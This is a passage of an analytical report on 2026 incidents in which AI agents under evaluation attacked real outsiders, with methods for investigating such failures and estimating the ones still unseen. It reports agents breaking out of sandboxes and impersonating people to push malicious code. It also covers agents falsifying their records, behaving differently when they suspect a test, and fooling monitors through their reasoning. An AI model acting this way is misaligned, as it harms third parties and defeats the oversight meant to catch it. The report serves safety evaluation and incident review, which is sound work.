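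Anthropic told its models that they were offline, apparently without any routine check that this was true. Irregular was working quickly, since it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release. Its logs were also of little help, because a hacking exercise requires attacks and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of them. In CAST, the model is also a controller because it chooses actions based on a picture of its situation. The prompt gave Mythos 5 a false picture, and Anthropic found that the model kept this picture despite considerable evidence against it. The two companies also seem to have lacked a shared description of how each test was set up.

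A CAST investigator would therefore recommend a written set-up that both companies approve, an automatic connection test and live monitoring. Anthropic now requires partners to meet specific conditions before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

CAST brings out the short deadlines and unhelpful logs, which a list of beliefs could easily omit. It is less suited to explaining a unanimous miss. Leveson discourages investigators from picking out a single root cause, so the method doesn't identify which doubt would have led to the missing test. It also starts from the organisations that had some control over the accident, so its map leaves out evaluators elsewhere who would have missed the same failure, and a reviewer needs to know what they believed too.

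### A risk that was acceptable for weaker models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, knew that its test machines were online. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 that compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

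AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led agents to think that the task had no solution within its scope. AISI doesn't think this mistake fully explains the attacks, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

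The assumption to question here is that agents would use the connection only to fetch tools. A team that doubted this could have run each new model for a few hours behind a filter that recorded every address the model tried to reach and blocked everything except download sites. This would have required little foresight, because AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and the team didn't need to predict that a model would invent people on GitHub.

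Beliefs left over from an old decision are hard to catch because they may once have been true. AISI's judgement may have been sound for the models it originally covered, so a reviewer who checks whether each decision was reasonable at the time could find nothing wrong. A simple remedy is for every approval to specify the most capable model it covers and to lapse when a stronger one arrives. AISI has gone further and now requires staff to justify internet access each time. In October, AISI (2026) followed up by examining how the models' own alignment failures had contributed, while maintaining that a test environment must prevent harm however the models behave.

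### Was it a rare coincidence?

OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks.

The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the work. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with its production instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of its four incidents, so none of them resembled hundreds of agents attacking together.

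A confluence is rare, though, only if its conditions are rare or seldom occur together. If three independent conditions each applied to one run in ten, all three would apply to one run in a thousand. OpenAI's figures look quite different. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators think the share that is truly impossible may be higher, at 30–40%. According to Wijk and colleagues, the experiments involved tens of thousands of agents, so thousands of them probably had a task that no model had solved. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so that condition applied to all of its runs.

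The messages weren't an independent accident either. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks their improvised communication grew out of that training. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 22% that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Something similar had happened in training on 8 May, when an agent without internet access tried to break through Artifactory to get files it needed from the internet.

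Rarity also depends on what one counts. Irregular found that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the true rate were one in 20,000 and a developer ran 5,000 such simulations for each release, the chance of at least one incident would be about 22% for a single release and 92% over ten. AISI's rates were far higher, with unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about one in five) and one of its 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

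### The case for a common cause

By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each disclosed that models under test had acted against outsiders, and the circumstances were similar.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, until agents found a way through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Task | Many tasks that no model has solved | Apparently no solution within scope in at least one case | Some prompts wrongly made the task look unsolvable |
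| Safeguards against hacking | Off | Off | Off |
| Main models | Internal research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Four Claude models, including Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |

These three observations are not independent. Mythos 5 was responsible for Anthropic's worst incident and 17 of AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two of the columns. Irregular says that several customers' disclosures concern the same underlying issue in its environments. The news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was among those that acknowledged an incident at Irregular.

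Despite that overlap, the simpler explanations of a single bad model or a single careless supplier don't account for every case. OpenAI's research model and Mythos 5 come from different companies, and OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its own machines. The cases all involved a very hard hacking exercise, an agent that would not give up, and evaluators who had done too little to guard against it attacking outsiders.

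The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* finds the common cause in the models, which kept pursuing a goal after their own reasoning had flagged a problem. That fits Anthropic's finding of recklessness, but it explains only why the models attacked, not why the evaluators didn't expect it. A reviewer needs both explanations, because a developer could train the recklessness out of one model and still hold the assumption that let the model do damage.

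Earlier incidents also count against the idea that this was a freak event. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents had been using a web security service to get round restrictions on internet access since at least 6 March. In May and June, agents tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The researchers link at least some of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents taken from recent Anthropic system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic may account for most of these only because it publishes more of its incidents.

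At least one possible counterexample comes from METR, which tests many of the same models. In August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. If METR also gives the models unsolvable tasks and an open connection, this result is some evidence against the common-cause reading. If it doesn't, the result is what we would expect under that reading. Anyone investigating the common cause should compare METR's set-up with the others', since the cases where nothing went wrong are as informative as the incidents.

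On present evidence, the common cause better explains why agents left a hard test and attacked somebody outside it. OpenAI's reading more plausibly explains the scale, since no other organisation has reported hundreds of agents joining an attack. Even the difference in scale may be one of degree. At AISI, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

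### Did ordinary security standards already cover it?

Some would say these incidents can be explained without a coincidence or a new kind of blind spot. Security engineers have long advised giving every program only the access it needs, separating systems from each other, and assuming that any single barrier may fail. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind. OpenAI had given many separate workloads the same Artifactory credentials, which let agents leave each other notes without exploiting any flaw. AISI's own guidelines recommended tailoring containment to each evaluation.

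This view is very practical because a developer can act on it without predicting anything about AI. It works very well for Anthropic's incidents and fairly well for AISI's. It is less complete for OpenAI's, because agents that discover unknown flaws can get through a barrier that meets every standard. Even there, better separation would have limited how far the agents got. Irregular itself warns that existing safeguards may not be enough for stronger models.

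It also doesn't explain why none of these organisations applied the standards fully here, even though they all employ people who know them. A possible reason is that, as Irregular observes, most security systems protect an organisation from outsiders, and few tools exist to protect outsiders from an organisation's own AI agents. AISI's sandbox fits that description. No agent tried to break into AISI's internal systems, and none needed to, because the way out to the public internet was open. OpenAI did try to control outbound traffic, but it had designed the controls around its "understanding of the threat at the time".

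The evaluators therefore probably all assumed that the model was just the thing they were measuring and that the test was a risk mainly to themselves. If they had doubted this, they would have asked before each test which people outside the organisation the model could reach and what would stop it. This is an inference from what the organisations did, and a reviewer with access to their risk assessments could check it.

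### A repeat after the warnings

A similar case followed in October 2026, about three months after the first disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data. The agents were in an alignment evaluation run by another company, Trajectory Labs.

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, summarises the accounts that Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published in November. Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for benchmark answers that did not exist, looked for hidden pages, and tried to slip commands into its database. Trajectory Labs then redirected them to a local copy of the site. The agents twice worked out that it was a copy,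 found the real site's IP address, and went back to it.

After July, an evaluator could no longer plausibly say that nobody had thought of agents attacking outsiders during a test. If the staff at Trajectory Labs had read the earlier reports, the failure should be graded "expected", with a safeguard that didn't work. But they may have read the reports and thought that the lesson didn't apply to their work. The summer's incidents all came from hacking tests, while Trajectory Labs was studying misalignment, and Anthropic had written that such behaviour was unlikely unless someone told the model to conduct a cyberattack. A warning about hacking tests is too narrow to protect people who don't think they are running one, so a reviewer should publish the false belief along with the details of the accident.

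In the October repeat, the agents correctly identified the simulation and left it for the real site. This also weakens confusion as an explanation of the earlier incidents, in which Anthropic's models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Better signs of reality might not be enough to stop an attack.

The October events are weaker evidence about rarity than they seem, though. Trajectory Labs itself combined the impossible task with the extreme persistence, so the events can't show how often the two occur together by chance. They do show that the combination is easy to produce. Oversight had also slipped when a manager went on medical leave, an ordinary lapse that contributed to the events.

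Epoch AI responded by proposing three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Consent would protect the site's owner, and to ask for it, evaluators would also have to write down whose systems the agents might reach. They had not asked that question before because of the assumption they shared.

### Why insiders miss it

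People rarely discuss a belief that they all share, and uneventful tests seem to confirm it. The first of Anthropic's four known incidents took place in January, but the company didn't discover any of them until July. Every uneventful run until then must have looked like evidence that the exercises were safe. Comparing plans with those of other organisations is little help when they hold the same belief. AISI notes that open internet access and disabled safeguards were common practice among evaluators, so a team that made this comparison would have found nothing unusual.

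People reviewing an accident can also adopt the belief that caused it. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that this reasoning was biased and that it had relied on it too heavily. Automated reviewers can make the same error. When Anthropic tried a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

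Outsiders are less likely to share the assumption, and even preparing material for them can help reveal it. Anthropic first searched only transcripts from tests in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. While collecting material for METR, it found another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

### What outside investigators are allowed to do

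METR has agreed to investigate both companies' incidents, on noticeably different terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, with extensions by mutual agreement |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI set | Extends beyond the period of the incidents |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers | "Wide-ranging access", including to employees, who may share confidential information |
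| Redaction | OpenAI could remove non-public information, apart from the investigation's broad scope and terms | Not mentioned in Anthropic's summary of the agreement |

At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't query the research model that led the attack or search the company's data directly, though they could request more data. They answered seven agreed questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but they reported that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment and used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

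Critics objected to calling such an inquiry independent when the company under investigation can censor the report and decline to invite the investigators back. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from admitting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Their report was still hard on OpenAI. They published the number of agents involved and described the agents' efforts to falsify their own records. OpenAI also asked them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out.

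The narrow scope is a bigger problem than the redactions for anyone looking for a shared assumption. The seven questions concern the models and the benchmark, not what OpenAI's staff had taken for granted, and the terms excluded the company's safeguards and the origins of the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for companies to log incidents systematically and open the worst to independent investigation, with a focus on what had driven the model's misbehaviour. To explain the evaluators' surprise, an investigator needs a second set of questions, dated test plans and risk approvals, the freedom to choose which period to examine, and confidential interviews with the decision-makers.

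She also needs the right to tell readers what a company has removed. METR had this right in its separate study of AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic made heavy redactions, which it said protected information that could speed up other developers, but METR was still allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

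Investigators have assumptions of their own. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts from OpenAI, and that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. It would have been sensible to check its readings with a second model from another developer.

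An outsider who works with several companies can also compare their lists of beliefs, which no insider can do. METR is well placed for this, since AISI intends to have it review the July incident too. But if METR investigates all three cases, any false belief of its own will affect all three reports, so it would be wise to have somebody else investigate at least one.

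## Searching for related failures and estimating what remains unseen

An assumption that hid one failure from every evaluator has probably hidden others. A reviewer can test her diagnosis by looking for them in old records, in replays of the incident, and in new tests of situations that depend on the same assumption. If she finds nothing, either the assumption hid fewer failures than she thought or her search was too weak, and she needs a way to tell which.

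### Searching old records

Old records are a good place to start because they show how models behaved before anyone was looking for this failure. In July 2026, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests so that the company could disclose quickly. The search found three of its four incidents. Anthropic had decided where to look based on its beliefs about which tests were online, and a false belief of that kind had led to the incidents.

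Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents. A first filter selected transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts selected, about 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

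Finding the four incidents again is some evidence that the search works, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic had also already found these four, so they may be easier to spot than most. The first filter might also have missed a model that wrecked an internal system without touching the internet.

An AI model used as the reader can also be misled by the reasoning in a transcript. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in that incident, but about 50% once Anthropic had removed the reasoning. Removing it isn't always better, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's break-in if that model hadn't remarked on the harm it had caused. It therefore makes sense to search old records both with and without the reasoning.

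AISI ran its own smaller search of about 40,000 old transcripts and close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Replaying the incident with one thing changed

To find out what caused the behaviour, investigators cut a transcript just before a harmful action, change one thing, and let the model continue from there many times. Another AI model simulates the computers, so nothing reaches the real internet. Anthropic did this for three of its incidents.

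| Model | What the investigators changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but attacked about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never used its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
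| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | It still acted against the company's site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | It acted against the site in 23% of runs, mostly just reading pages |
| Internal research model | Let it give up without penalty if the exercise broke | It always gave up within four turns of finding its target offline |

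The incidents looked alike, but the models responded to different changes. If a developer had concluded from the transcripts that its models only needed clearer signs that the situation was real, adding those signs would have fixed very little. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real and acted on the assumption that it was allowed to attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. During a long task, software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary, first removing misleading words such as "persona" and then adding up to 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when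 asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the model from using its original route. A likely reason is that Anthropic put its statement in the newest output, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of past work. The scope reminders had also lost much of their effect after only three turns. If the position of the information explains the difference, a warning in the instructions at the start of a thirty-hour task may have little effect by the end.

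Replays are much better for finding causes than for measuring how often a failure happens, because the model starts from a half-finished attack. In AISI's replay, six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they classified it as harmful to real people. Two of the six, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1, almost never attempted such an attack when they started a task without one under way.

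### Testing neighbouring cases

Investigators also need new scenarios that share the suspected assumption but differ from the incident in other ways. Anthropic built hacking exercises with no solution inside the permitted scope, and coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. AISI wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

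| Model | Severely harmful act in Anthropic's hacking exercise | Attempted delivery of malicious code in AISI's challenges | Attempted escape in Anthropic's coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% | 0% |

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the worst of these models, but they differ on how much better its successors are. Mythos 5.1 improved on it by a factor of about 2.5 in Anthropic's exercise and about 200 in AISI's, partly because Anthropic's count included acts such as faking an identity. Anthropic's automated auditor also tries to draw out bad behaviour, so its figure of roughly 30% for the newer models is not an estimate of how often they would behave badly at work.

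The problem also appeared in the coding tasks, where the models ranked differently than in the hacking exercise. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of coding runs, more often than Mythos 5, but did something severely harmful in only 27% of hacking runs. A developer that had recreated only the hacking exercise would have thought Sonnet 4.6 was one of its safer models.

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored attacked in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore elicit the behaviour, which makes the absence of attacks by the production models more informative. If no model had attacked, the scenario might simply have been too artificial.

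Two models with no observed attacks can still pose different risks. In AISI's challenges, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that doing so would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and might well attack if those obstacles were smaller. For each harmless run, a reviewer should therefore record why the model did not attack.

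### When the model suspects a test

The newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's challenges, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that the challenge might be a test of their alignment. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, since the newer models may have behaved better because they recognised the test.

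Some arithmetic shows how much this weakens the result. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If its true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the runs are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. Now suppose it had suspected a test in 90% of the runs and always behaved well when it did. Only 30 runs would then say anything about its behaviour when it thinks a task is real, and seeing no attacks in 30 runs is compatible with a rate of nearly 10%. (Even 300 is generous, because AISI ran each of its 100 scenarios three times.)

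Reviewers can't determine how many runs to discard just by counting those in which a model mentions a test. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. It may have suspected more than it wrote down, or the question may have prompted that answer.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise the measured failure rate. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful with real people. Similarly, in Anthropic's hacking exercise, the newer Claude models did severe harm only in runs where they said the environment was simulated.

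The result for Mythos 5 is the most reliable, because the model rarely mentioned an alignment test and had already attacked real people. The low rates for its successors are encouraging, but they aren't a good enough reason for a developer to remove a safeguard.

### Estimating how many failures remain

The easiest way to estimate how many failures a search has missed is to compare the findings of two teams working separately. Suppose Team A finds 30 flaws in a model, Team B finds 20, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. Team A has found 12 of Team B's 20, or 60%. If Team B's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws, Team A has found about 60% of the total, which is therefore about 30 / 0.6, or 50. Together the teams have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 flaws, so about 12 remain unseen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

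With samples this small, chance alone gives the estimated total a standard error of about six. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same flaw. If the reviewer describes flaws more broadly and finds 15 matches instead of 12, the estimated total falls to 40. If she is stricter and finds only eight, it rises to 75. She should decide how broadly to describe flaws before comparing the lists.

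A bigger problem is that the method assumes the teams miss flaws independently. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, 20 easy to find and 80 hard. Team A finds 90% of the easy flaws and 15% of the hard ones, and Team B finds 60% and 10%.

| | Number of flaws | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10.8 |
| Hard | 80 | 12 | 8 | 1.2 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

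On average, the teams report the same numbers as before, and the reviewer again estimates 50 flaws with 12 unseen. There are actually 100 flaws, with 62 unseen. The estimate is too low because both teams found the same flaws easy to detect, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and this inflated the overlap. The estimate can instead be too high if the teams divide the work, because they will then have few findings in common.

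An overlap count covers only flaws that both teams have some chance of finding. If the model also had 40 flaws that neither team could find, or 4,000, the teams' reported numbers and the resulting estimate would be the same. UK AISI describes a possible example of such a flaw. It tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of research and found none, but noted that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, which its method might not catch. Two teams using that method could therefore agree completely and both be wrong. Reviewers should treat an overlap estimate as a minimum unless the teams deliberately searched different areas.

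**Good-Turing estimation**, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is a way to estimate how likely the next finding is to be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of findings. If evaluators have recorded 40 findings and 10 kinds appear only once, the estimated chance is 10/40, or 25%.

This works because each of the 40 findings can be treated as if it had been found after the other 39. It would then have been new only if nothing else on the list was of its kind, which is true of 10 of the 40. A developer can use the same calculation to judge when further searching has become less useful. If the evaluators reach 80 findings and only four kinds have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next finding is of a new kind has fallen to 5%.

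The Good-Turing estimate depends heavily on how people sort the findings. If Anthropic's four incidents are all classed as "a model attacked outsiders during a hacking exercise", the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is zero. If the kinds are narrower, such as "published a malicious package" and "attacked a company with the same name", all four differ and the estimate is 100%. Four incidents are far too few for this method. It also assumes that the next finding will come from the same sort of search, so a low estimate doesn't show that a new red team, model or use would reveal few new kinds of failure.

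The third method is to plant flaws and see how many the evaluators find. If a developer hides 20 known problems and the evaluators find 15, their detection rate is about 75%. If they also find 30 real flaws, the total number of real flaws is about 30 / 0.75, or 40, which leaves about ten unseen. Because 20 is a small sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, which would put the real total between 33 and 59.

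Planting is the only one of these methods that can reveal a flaw everyone misses, because the developer knows the right answers. If all the evaluators overlook the same five planted flaws, the reviewer can ask what those five have in common. But people can plant only flaws they have thought of, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. If evaluators detect real flaws only half as often as planted ones, the 30 real findings imply a total of 80. Developers can reduce this problem by reusing real incidents that the evaluators haven't heard about.

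### A game with a planted objective

Anthropic tried planting on a much more ambitious scale in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal.

The goal was to please the automated scorers used in training, including in ways users would not want. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 quirks that such scorers supposedly had, such as giving higher marks to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these quirks and to avoid admitting its goal when questioned.

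Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model in unusual ways, and using tools to pick out concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the goal.

These four teams all faced the same flaw, while the evaluators who found 15 of 20 planted problems faced many different ones, so three successes out of four shouldn't be read as a 75% detection rate like the one above. The game does suggest that access matters a lot. If talking to the model isn't enough to reveal a goal like this, every team with only that access will miss it. But only one team was in that position, and it may have failed because of its skill or luck rather than its access.

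The teams also had an advantage over real evaluators because they knew the exercise was built around something hidden. An evaluator working before a release doesn't know whether there is anything to find and is under pressure to finish. The successes therefore show what a well-equipped team can find when it has good reason to keep looking. UK AISI later ran a similar game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

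### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in a test

Some failures stay unseen because they are rare. A test may use a thousand prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from small samples.

A model that refuses a dangerous request usually had some small probability of complying. Researchers with access to the model can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the answer to appear. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability of a prompt. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they studied how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

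They found that −log *p* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold, where *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt expected among *n*. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor again gives about 2.7 for the worst in 10,000, or one chance in 460. Applying it once more gives about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, or one chance in 60. A behaviour that looked negligible in the test would then be quite likely to appear if somebody tried that last prompt a few dozen times.

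Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest values in each test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, the share was 72%. In a safety test, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it, and their method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

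Later work deals with the chance that a prompt, asked repeatedly, will eventually get a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions without trying to bypass their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

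Taking 10,000 samples for every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, they count each such answer as one-hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that innocuous rewording of a question could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

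These methods would have been of limited use before the incidents of 2026. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and a test machine with an accidental internet connection breaks that assumption. Their method, like Chen and colleagues' forecasts, also requires someone to name the behaviour first. Once someone has named a failure, though, such a forecast is a better basis for estimating its probability than an evaluator's intuition.

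### Choosing what to change

Adding a test that reproduces an incident takes little effort and catches relapses. Anthropic has made its hacking, sandbox and Hugging Face scenarios part of its standard pre-release checks. If it had had the hacking scenario when choosing between two versions of Mythos 5, a rate anywhere near 82% would have been very hard to dismiss as normal variation. But a test for the exact incident can't reveal much about the next one, as the different rankings in hacking and coding show.

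Testing the whole class takes more work. One way is to list the features that made the incident possible and vary each of them. A developer might choose four types of work, four reasons why the task can't be finished, and four kinds of outsider whom the model could harm, which gives 64 combinations including the original incident. The developer can test a random selection and hold back the rest. Anthropic is moving in this direction, with plans to test impossible tasks, runs lasting thousands of turns, and settings with several agents.

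Wider safety margins are the best response when the estimates suggest that a lot remains unseen, because they work without knowing what the unseen failures are. They include isolating test machines, limiting how long agents run unattended, and setting stricter thresholds. A developer can base the size of a margin on the known error of its forecasting method. If it will accept a risk of one in 10,000 and its forecasts are usually right to within a factor of ten, it should require a forecast below one in 100,000. If its forecasts were as accurate as those Jones and colleagues made from 900 prompts, the true risk would be more than ten times the forecast at most 14% of the time.

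If a reviewer has traced the failure to a specific cause and the evaluators find nearly all planted problems, the reviewer can reasonably concentrate on tests. But if a quarter of new findings are still of a new kind, more tests for known failures will leave the developer badly exposed to unknown ones, and most of the effort should go into safety margins.

A developer risks fitting its models to the last failure, whichever tests it adds. Anthropic now trains models on some impossible tasks that reward only accepting failure, and it also tests them on impossible tasks, so a model could pass by learning to recognize such exercises. Some evidence suggests that the training does more than teach this recognition. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these and similar exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a separate set of scenarios, compared with 4 for the released version,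 on a ten-point scale where lower is better. However, that set contained only 12 scenarios, and they came from the same auditing tool that Anthropic uses for its other tests.

Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it, which was useful but adds to the risk, because later models may train on it and learn to recognise the scenario. Held-out tests, which the developer doesn't use while fixing the problem, give some protection. If a model passes 98% of the tests used during the fix but only 80% of the held-out ones, the fix probably hasn't corrected the underlying behaviour. Held-out tests become less useful over time, because the developer learns something about them whenever it acts on a result. Someone therefore has to keep writing new ones, preferably people who didn't write the old ones.

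## Choosing red teams that miss different things

A developer that hires another red team wants it to find what the existing teams miss. Neither a good reputation nor varied backgrounds guarantee that.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws and Team A has found 60 of them. The developer can afford one more team and has two candidates.

| | Stronger candidate | Weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws it would find | 50 | 30 |
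| Of those, flaws Team A already has | 45 | 12 |
| New flaws | 5 | 18 |
| Flaws that it and Team A would both miss | 35 | 22 |
| Flaws both would miss if they erred independently | 20 | 28 |

The weaker team finds more than three times as many flaws that Team A missed as the stronger team does. The stronger team has trouble with the same flaws as Team A, so together they miss far more than two independent teams would. The weaker team does relatively well where Team A does badly, so that pair misses fewer flaws than two independent teams would.

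A real developer doesn't know the total number of flaws, but it can still count new findings. It can also have each candidate team test an older model whose flaws the developer knows, including some it planted. The developer should hire the candidate that finds the most flaws the current teams missed, weighted by severity, since five ways to take over a server may matter more than 18 ways to make a model rude.

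Developers that skip the trial often rely on keeping their red teams from talking to each other, hoping the teams will make different mistakes. In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether separating teams has this effect.

### Separate programmers, same mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Once each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

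Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

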